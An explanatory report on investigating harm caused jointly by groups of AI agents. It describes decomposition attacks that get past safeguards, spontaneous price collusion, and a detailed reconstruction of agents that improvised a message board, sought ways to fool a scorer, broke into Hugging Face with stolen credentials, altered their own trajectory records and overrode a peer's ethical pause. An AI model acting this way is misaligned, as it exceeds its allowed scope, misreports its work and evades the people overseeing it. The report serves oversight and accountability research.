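# Attributing intent and responsibility when AI agents cause harm together

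## How several harmless-looking agents can produce one harm

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Companies now run agents in groups, and a group can cause harm that can't be explained from any single agent's record. For example, one agent draws up a list, another writes a letter and a third sends it, and people would object only to the combination. Attributing the harm means establishing which agents produced it, what information each one had, whether anything in the group aimed at it, and which person or organisation is accountable for it.

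### From one request to one answer

A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its hardware allows. Each running copy, called a model instance, has the same weights (the fixed numbers that make up the model) but its own context, the text it has received and produced so far. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, therefore treats every instance as a distinct agent, even when a single specification produced them all.

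A model instance works as an agent when software runs it in a loop of planning, acting through a tool and observing the result. A trajectory is the record of one run, including its inputs, reasoning, actions and results. The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts or answers.

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found few organisations that connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which an agent called the orchestrator divides a task, gives each worker agent one part to carry out, and combines the results.

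For example, a programmer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review a change to a program. The instance that receives the request acts as orchestrator and starts three workers, with separate prompts to check the style, look for security holes, and see whether the tests cover the new code. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the orchestrator passes an ordinary worker only its prompt, not the earlier conversation, so the prompt has to contain any file path or decision the worker needs. (A worker called a "fork" instead starts with a copy of the whole conversation.) The workers run side by side, reading files and calling tools, but the orchestrator receives only each worker's final message. It then combines the three messages into one answer for the programmer, perhaps condensing them.

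The worker does not see the orchestrator's reason for assigning the job, and the orchestrator does not see how the worker did it. Workers can start workers of their own, so one request may grow into a tree of agents. Anthropic lets developers cap how deep the tree goes, how many agents run at once and how much the whole run spends.

A monitor is a model, program or person that reads these records to detect misconduct. In the simplest arrangement, per-instance oversight, the monitor judges each trajectory on its own. This catches a worker whose own trajectory shows it deleting a database. It misses joint misbehaviour, a harmful outcome that several agents produce together and no single trajectory explains, when each trajectory looks innocent. To detect that, an investigator needs the joint record, meaning the trajectories, messages and shared files of all the agents involved, linked and put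 in time order. Claude Code stores workers' transcripts in separate files, so the joint record has to be assembled even for a single request within one company.

### Why workers see so little

People can have innocent reasons for limiting what worker agents know, including cost. Everything an agent reads stays in its context, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the accumulated text slows responses and raises the cost in tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. A worker can read fifty files and return only a paragraph, which keeps the files out of the main agent's context.

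Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may forget earlier instructions, lose track of the objective or stray from their roles as the context fills up.

Privacy is another risk, because developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, and the models don't reliably track who is allowed to know what. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites tests in which models leaked private information roughly 40% of the time when summarising meetings between several parties, although the prompt had told them to protect it. Its remedies are a separate context for each task and each client, and a rule that an agent receives only the data it is allowed to pass on.

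The last reason is containment. An attacker can put text in a web page or email to hijack whichever agent reads it. If that agent is a worker whose only tools are reading and searching, hijacking it gains the attacker little, and the attack could reach the orchestrator mainly through the worker's final message. Anthropic's Claude Code scans that message for text that imitates its own control tags and neutralizes it before the orchestrator reads the message.

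Showing each worker only its own fragment of a task can be good engineering, but an orchestrator can also do it to hide the goal. An investigator who sees only the worker's trajectory may not be able to tell which happened.

### Three routes to joint misbehaviour

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 44 researchers, sorts the failures of agent groups by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate where people want them to compete (collusion). Sorting failures by how the harm came to be spread over several agents is more useful for attribution.

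Someone can split a harmful goal into subtasks for several agents so that no subtask reveals the goal. This method, called decomposition, defeats safeguards because a model can refuse only requests it recognises as harmful. The splitting may be done by a person or an orchestrator; in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human hackers had Claude do it for them. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that paired a capable model with strict safeguards (Claude 3 Opus) with a weaker one whose safeguards the experimenters had disabled (Llama 2 70B). When asked to produce vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. The pair succeeded 43% of the time when the experimenters sent the difficult but innocent parts to the strong model and the plainly harmful parts to the weak one. Both models are long obsolete, so the percentages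 are out of date, but the method does not depend on either model.

Agents may also start cooperating when nobody asked them to. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a message board they improvised out of file names. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a milder case, in which three to eight agents played sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings. Each of those later trajectories, read alone, shows a seller monitoring its competitors, as sellers ordinarily do.

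Finally, ordinary actions can combine into an accident. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. The agents had no other means of coordinating, so they set up programs that retried up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. In AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

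In some accidents, the individual agents do misbehave. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. They mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated by locking accounts and planting code that killed rival processes. Each agent's trajectory contains misconduct, but no single trajectory is enough to explain the fight, because the cause was three incompatible instructions and each agent had seen only its own.

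Cooperation that no one asked for can be hard to distinguish from accident. Instances of one model tend to do similar things in similar contexts. In an early version of an Anthropic game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. When sellers match prices through a public board, an observer can't tell from the prices alone whether they are colluding or are copies of one model reacting alike to the same information.

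### Why safe members do not make a safe group

Overseeing each agent separately assumes that if every agent is safe, the group is too. Hammond and colleagues give the standard reason to doubt this, which is that interacting parts can together behave in ways that none of them does individually. For example, a termite colony is good at building mounds even though a single termite may be unable to build one.

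The paper argues that a group can have goals, as well as capabilities, that its individual members lack. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it ascribes a goal to a system only where doing so helps to predict what the system will do. There is little reason to say that a single termite plans to build a mound, but saying that the colony is building one predicts the colony's behavior very well. The paper's own example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is programmed to raise engagement or filter out disliked posts, and together they push the users' politics steadily in one direction.

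In 2025 Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of AI agents could have dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has. They called this part of their survey speculative and knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson says events have since confirmed the warning. The evidence seems much stronger for capabilities than for goals. The 2024 experiment showed a pair of models doing what neither could do alone, but it is hard to demonstrate that a group has a goal that none of its members has.

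*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even when neither has the capabilities to reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule with an "and" in it. Suppose that reading confidential files and sending mail outside the company are each permitted, and that anyone who can do both can leak the files. If one agent can only read and the other can only send, they can leak the files only by working together. This happens because the rule requires both capabilities. If every rule led from one capability to one other, any path to the leak would start from a single capability, and an agent with that capability could leak the files alone. A safety review that maps risks only as arrows between pairs of capabilities will therefore miss the problem.

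In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) also conclude, from the theory of computation, that agents that can each be proved safe may still behave unsafely as a group. They argue that even a single agent's safety cannot always be verified. For example, an agent might run some program and, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. With limits on context and running time, the question becomes answerable in principle but is still intractable.

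These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but only testing can show how often real groups go wrong. Judging a group by its individual members can also underestimate it. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report that several agents voting on a decision can correct one another's errors, making the group more reliable than its members.

### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an orchestrator to cut refund payouts, and the orchestrator divides the job among four workers. Worker A ranks customers by how unlikely they are to complain. Worker B writes a refusal letter, although a standard letter already exists. Workers C1 and C2 both send refusals, though either alone would have covered the whole list. As a result, the company refuses valid claims from the customers least likely to complain.

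Each task has an innocent use. A company might predict who will complain so that it can staff its telephones, and it needs to write and send refusal letters because some claims are invalid. The combination is wrong because a ranking of who is least likely to complain determines who goes unpaid.

The facts so far fit more than one explanation. Perhaps the orchestrator worked out that quiet customers are the easiest to cheat, and divided the job so that no worker would notice. Or perhaps it requested the ranking for an ordinary purpose and then reused it as a mailing list. Worker B's unneeded letter and the duplicated sending also matter, because they complicate the obvious ways of scoring each worker's contribution.

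### Four questions that people run together

When one person does something wrong on purpose, a single account covers what happened, what caused it, who intended it and who should be held responsible. When a group of agents causes harm, these are separate questions, and the answer to one is weak evidence for the answer to the next.

An investigator would first use the record to establish which instance did what, in which order, and what passed between them. In the refund case, that includes whether Worker A's ranking reached C1 and C2 directly or whether the orchestrator altered it first. These facts alone don't determine who is to blame.

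Whether an agent caused an outcome depends on what would have happened without it. If C1 were removed, the same customers would still receive refusals, and the same is true of C2. This test therefore identifies neither agent as the cause, even though someone sent the letters. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways in which causal attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. They call the last of these diffuse causation. Better logging will not help in such cases, because there is no decisive step to record. Reid and colleagues hold that an investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together.

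An agent's knowledge and intent are separate from its causal contribution. Worker A's ranking may have been indispensable even if nothing in its context mentioned refunds, while another agent might have had the whole plan in its context and contributed nothing that mattered. Words like "know" and "intend" also need care when applied to a model. Reid and colleagues use them to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without making claims about any underlying understanding. Dennett's test similarly requires only that the ascription be useful for prediction. Either approach is adequate for an investigation, provided that the investigator says what observation would count against the ascription.

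People and organisations must answer for the harm, chiefly the developer that trained the model and the deployer that put it to use, because dismissal is no penalty for a worker agent that existed for four minutes. An investigator can identify the agent at fault and still be unable to trace it to anyone accountable, for example because several departments ran their agents under one shared account. Conversely, a company can assign responsibility for its refund system to a named manager in advance, and that manager then answers for the harm whether or not anyone finds a decisive step.

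*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives a formal version of the conflict. It models groups of humans and agents and scores each member's access to knowledge of the outcome. Two of its conditions are that only members who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility, and that no member's share exceeds what they were in a position to know. If three members with knowledge scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 contributed to a harm, they can bear at most 0.7 of the responsibility under these conditions. The other 0.3 goes unassigned unless someone is held responsible for more than they could have known. When the scores add up to 1 or more, dividing responsibility in proportion to knowledge works. But the paper proves that once the group's combined autonomy passes a certain threshold, no allocation can satisfy both conditions and also assign all of the responsibility in meaningful individual shares.

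## Rebuild the joint record: the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. No single trajectory explains the attack, so investigators had to rebuild the joint record, and their published work is the fullest public example of how to do it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed the episode over six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI published its own account, a blog post and a technical report, on the same day in August as their report.

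### From an impossible task to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a target program and one vulnerability in it, and the agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

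OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and reduced their safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, but they all installed software from the same internal service and found they could leave text there for others to read. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the service.

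Within hours the agents had a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They held back from using it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass the check they expected. They turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

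On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and by that afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. Agents dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, and the total reached about 700. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

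At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. It disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating only on July 19, after an alert about its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face connected the two companies' records by confirming that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

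### A coordinator that nobody appointed

One agent became the group's orchestrator without a human assigning it that role. On the morning of July 9, the agent that had founded the board was running down its budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. The founder sent the new agent a file of notes. The new agent then began assigning work, sending hundreds of assignments over the following days, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

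Agents that accepted this work often passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues drew 30 trajectories at random and found that 9 of the agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even at the low end, roughly one agent in six received work that began with a single peer that no one had appointed, in many cases perhaps without dealing with that peer directly.

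Agents other than the coordinator directed the attack on Hugging Face, including the one that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. The coordinator sent some assignments once the attack was under way, hoping that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seems to have lost interest when agents found no connection. The search for credentials began with the founder, which asked on July 9 whether anyone on the board had any. A different agent took up the search and found some a day later. An investigator who stopped after identifying the busiest organiser would have misdescribed how the attack began.

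The agents also did not always coordinate well. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to object and GO to approve, and they often obeyed these messages. But one agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Another complained on the board that a peer's programs were blocking its own and that the peer had ignored requests to pause.

### Choosing which trajectories to collect

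An investigator has to decide which trajectories belong in the joint record before knowing what happened. Wijk and colleagues began their first visit, at the end of July, with about 80 trajectories and a partial reconstruction of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 trajectories and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. The copy held 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of some 6,000 files that agents had split up to post, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

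OpenAI had assembled the set of about 285 trajectories by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities that agents used. A search like this favours agents that did something conspicuous, and can easily miss an agent that asked a question, handed over notes or assigned work to others.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym trajectory from July 7 to July 13 that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 trajectories, and the combined set came to about 1,300. Selecting trajectories by contact with a shared resource seems the better rule for any case of suspected joint misbehaviour, because the investigator doesn't need to know in advance which agents did something wrong.

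The investigators' account changed a good deal as the set of trajectories grew. After the first visit, they wrote that they could draw no confident conclusions. With 285 trajectories, they could describe how agents reasoned about ethics and the kinds of message they sent, but remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They had also mistaken the coordinator, whose name began with PHASEONE, for a stage in one of the group's projects. They realised it was an agent only when they had the full set, which also let them follow the large projects from start to finish for the first time. From the full set, they also learned that agents had altered some of the trajectories they were reading.

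### Linking each message to its writer and readers

Agents on the board chose their own names, and the investigators were at first unsure whether a name always meant the same agent. They searched the trajectories for the action that had posted each message and found that names were fairly reliable, with exceptions. On July 13 an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as somebody else and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which shows whether two messages came from the holder of the same key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages. Because a name alone doesn't prove who wrote a message, an investigator should check it against the trajectories.

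Finding the readers is harder, since a message on a public board may have had hundreds of readers or none. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every trajectory in sections short enough to fit in its context. From each section, the model picked the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important the agent read. A read counted only if the agent did something with the message. The model also rated each read from 1 to 5 by how much the agent changed its behaviour afterwards.

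These ratings made it possible to measure influence as well as traffic. At 16:00 on July 11, most communication on the board concerned Hugging Face, but among messages rated highly important the share was about 90%. The method clearly overcounts, producing about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board contained. Wijk and colleagues think most of the excess consists of messages that agents tried and failed to post.

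Knowing what each agent read also helps with a problem raised in the previous section, where copies of one model may do the same thing without any contact. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, and in its chain of thought it treated the mailbox as a new convention of its own. The investigators believe it did not get the idea from the earlier mailbox. Later, an agent opened another agent's mailbox, wrote in its chain of thought that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. If investigators had only the board, this would look like one idea spreading from agent to agent.

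### Putting actions in order

The trajectories came with rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance because it had checked the date on its computer. They assumed that every step between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, this method would date step 120 to 10:10.

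To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes of the true time. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Errors of hours are possible where an agent went a long time without seeing a clock, or near the start or end of a trajectory, and errors that large can reverse the apparent direction of influence between two agents. At least three agents seem to have altered their own records before the agent that popularized the idea did, but the investigators acknowledge that this may only be a dating error.

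OpenAI's technical report has its own list of dated events, so the two chronologies can be compared.

| Event (all times UTC) | Independent investigation | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board | July 8, about 23:00 | July 8, 16:01 |
| Agent posts Hugging Face credentials | July 10, about 09:40 | July 10, 09:41 |
| Agent first extracts data from a Hugging Face server | July 11, about 04:40 | July 11, 04:38 |
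| Agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server | July 11, about 16:00 | July 11, 16:07 |

The accounts' times for the attack agree to within minutes, but their times for the start of the board differ by seven hours, probably because they define its start differently. According to Wijk and colleagues, the founder discovered and tested its ability to create entries about seven hours before it asked anyone for help. OpenAI seems to have dated the board from one of those tests. Neither time marks the start of contact between agents, because some were already using a smaller board elsewhere by 17:00. The accounts also differ on what the agent posted on July 10. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

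### Searching more than a thousand trajectories

Most of the trajectories were many millions of tokens long, so nobody could read them all. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents without clear benefit to the helper, deceiving humans, tampering with trajectories, and trying to alert humans. They call these searches classifier sweeps. For each stretch of a trajectory, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance. Other instances of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up their findings. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps.

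A sweep finds only what investigators think to look for. An early sweep for deception missed the altered records. A dedicated sweep on the third visit led to at least 96 trajectories that agents had successfully altered, but it missed the founder's, which the investigators came across separately. For rare behaviour, people need to check every hit by hand. The search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten results, and the investigators kept three to six after discarding the false ones.

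Wijk and colleagues also ran short of time, and say they could not absorb much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps. Two of those three covered joint projects and team structure, probably the most useful subjects for working out who was responsible for what. Sweeps only locate behaviour, so investigators still have to determine which action produced the outcome, either by hand or with automated failure attribution.

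### Estimating what is missing

The investigators' most reusable method tests whether the joint record is complete. They drew messages at random from the board and looked for each one's author among the trajectories they held. Because the board was a separate source, a message whose author they could not find pointed to a missing trajectory. They could not use the list of important messages for this test because they had compiled it from trajectories they already had.

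The investigators first ran the test on the set of 285. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify who wrote only 3 of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for messages it had failed to match, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

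A result of 3 out of 15 is a crude estimate, compatible with a true share from about 7% to 45%. But every version of the test showed that most of the attack was missing from the data. On August 3, before the test, the investigators had proposed collecting a much broader set, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing one because assembling more would take a long time. OpenAI collected the larger set after the investigators reported the gap, and the measurement seems to be what changed its decision.

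Using the final set of about 1,300 trajectories, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. They matched another six to an agent in the set but couldn't find the action, usually because the trajectory ended too early or because a reset of the agent's computer had erased that part. They could not attribute the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the trajectories captured only a little over 90% of it. An investigator should report both figures, since a record can include every agent and still be missing some of their actions.

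This test does not cover channels that nobody copied. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and in other parts of the shared software service. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through that service. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not check it closely.

### The reasons agents gave

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. The joint record supports a somewhat different explanation. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the trajectories of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 on July 11, and label the motives each one expressed, allowing more than one per agent.

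| Motive expressed in the trajectory | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' trajectories | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

OpenAI's first explanation was more incomplete than wrong, since 89 of the agents did want solutions or trajectories. But when the model labeled each agent with one main motive, that motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and getting solutions or trajectories for roughly 30%. The difference matters for judging how far the agents were acting as a group, because a stolen solution helps an agent with one task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board. The investigators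 had no time to check these labels in detail, so small differences between the counts mean little.

Only 25 of the 100 had a direct assignment or mentioned a division of labour, so orders explain only part of the participation. Most agents seem to have joined after learning on the board that the attack was working.

Helping peers ranked last among the motives for the attack but mattered more in other projects. Agents believed that once the illegitimate flag had appeared in their trajectory, the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. Some of these agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own run but might teach the others something. Recruiters also put pressure on agents. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another argued that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that it would keep its promise, though Wijk and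 colleagues could not confirm that it did.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In samples of 10 to 30 trajectories, agents often wrote that they or their peers were doing something unintended, and the investigators found none that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the test. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope and then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

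OpenAI's blog post describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Its chain of thought included "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then ended the pause by writing GO on the board and setting a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, because they did not consistently distrust goals that came from peers. The pause and its reason are in the first agent's trajectory, so a monitor that read only the second agent's trajectory would see a short approval without the objection it overrode.

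Outright refusal was rare. One agent saw that somebody had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Another could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, but they can't all be counted as refusals, because some may have stayed out for other reasons, such as their runs having ended.

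In one case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The veto was posted under the name 38148C, and an agent of that name had found the Hugging Face credentials and first extracted data from the company's servers. If this was the same agent, an investigator who read only the veto would think much better of it than its other actions warrant.

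Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others noted that they had no user to tell or no way to report externally, and did not look for one. Some raised the matter on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority to report to. These numbers cover only what agents wrote down, and determining whether such statements amount to intent requires more formal tests.

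### Weaknesses of the investigation

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until July 19. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they had no way to replay an episode with one message removed to see whether the agent would still have joined.

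According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert connected the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, the leaders in charge of the response did not appreciate that agents had been communicating. People inside the company had therefore seen important pieces of the joint record weeks before the attack, but nobody had combined them.

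OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the independent report. It limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

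Some of the evidence was unreliable. In about 7% of the trajectories, agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and gave little thought to human readers. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but a careful one would be harder to notice. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found altered results in trajectories that OpenAI had given them. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use different logs from the trajectories OpenAI shared. Agents may also have altered the board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it before OpenAI copied it on July 20.

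The most serious weakness is probably the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, because instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of trajectories. It also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second instance, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

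The investigators did not notice the model deliberately lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". But nobody could have covered this much material in six days without AI help. The chronology seems fairly reliable because it is based on message tracing and agrees with OpenAI's separate list of events. The motive counts and the conclusions about deception depend much more on the model's judgement. Repeating those sweeps with a model from another developer would have been a useful check.

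### What to log

Much of this work went into recovering facts that a computer system could have recorded at the time. The table lists the five most useful fields to record and what the investigators had to do without them.

| Field | What to record for each action | How the investigators coped without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent task | The agent's original task, and the assignment it is currently carrying out | Estimated the coordinator's reach from 30 trajectories drawn at random |
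| Sender | An identity issued by the system, unique to each instance | Searched the trajectories for the action behind each self-chosen name |
| Recipient | Which agents opened a message, as well as whom it addressed | Had a model infer the important reads |
| Shared resources | Every file, cache or service the agent read from or wrote to | Searched the trajectories for the board's address, and could miss channels they did not know about |
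| Time | The system's own time for each action | Estimated times from moments when an agent saw a clock |

OpenAI's technical report shows why the sender field needs care. In May and June, many of OpenAI's agents shared a single credential for the software service, so the credential did not identify which agent had written an entry. After the rebuild, agents could post to the board without identifying themselves. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its controls were meant to address.

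The parent task field needs two entries, one for the agent's original task and one for the task it is currently working on, because the two can be very different. By July 11, many agents whose task was to exploit one test program were doing work for peers. That work looks strange to an investigator who has only the original task on file, but recording the current task as well lets the investigator trace the work back to whoever requested it. In the refund case, the same field would show whether the orchestrator requested the ranking for the refusals or for something else and reused it later.

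The system should write these logs as events happen, store them where agents can't reach them, and keep the parts that a reset would otherwise erase. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But if a monitor judges trajectories one at a time, an investigator still has to work out how they connect.

Even a company's complete logs cover only its own systems. Some of the agents exchanged files through outside services, including public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A company can record that its agent uploaded a file, but an investigator needs the outside service's logs to learn who opened it.

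## Trace which agents caused the outcome

Once the joint record is assembled, an investigator can ask which agents' actions caused the outcome. Software developers ask a similar question when a team of agents gets a task wrong. They call this failure attribution, and nearly all the published methods come from their work.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution usually means finding the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The responsible agent is the one that took that step. Suppose one agent misreads a figure in a table, a second uses the figure in a calculation, and a third reports the result. The result would have been right if the first agent had read the table correctly, or if the second had checked the figure against the table. The misreading is the decisive error because it came first.

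*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the task and Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of its 184 labelled logs, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. Experts read the logs, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. They did not rerun the systems, so each label is their judgement of what correcting that step would have done.

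The paper tested three ways of having a language model do the experts' job. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and decides after each step whether the decisive error has happened. In binary search, the model picks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. All-at-once named the correct agent most often, 53.5% of the time, and step-by-step found the correct step most often, but only 14.2% of the time.

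*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing finds the right step 19.1% of the time in the logs of the algorithm-assembled teams. All three methods' step scores were below that.

### Methods that follow the error

One way to improve on this is to train a model specifically for this task, but that requires far more labelled failures than experts can produce by hand. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 2,000 automatically. If a run had failed, a model proposed a correction to each step in turn, and the system reran everything after that step, until a correction made the run succeed. If a run had succeeded, they corrupted a step and kept the run if it then failed. They used these labelled failures to train a small model with 8 billion parameters, which did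 better on most measures than much larger general-purpose models of the time.

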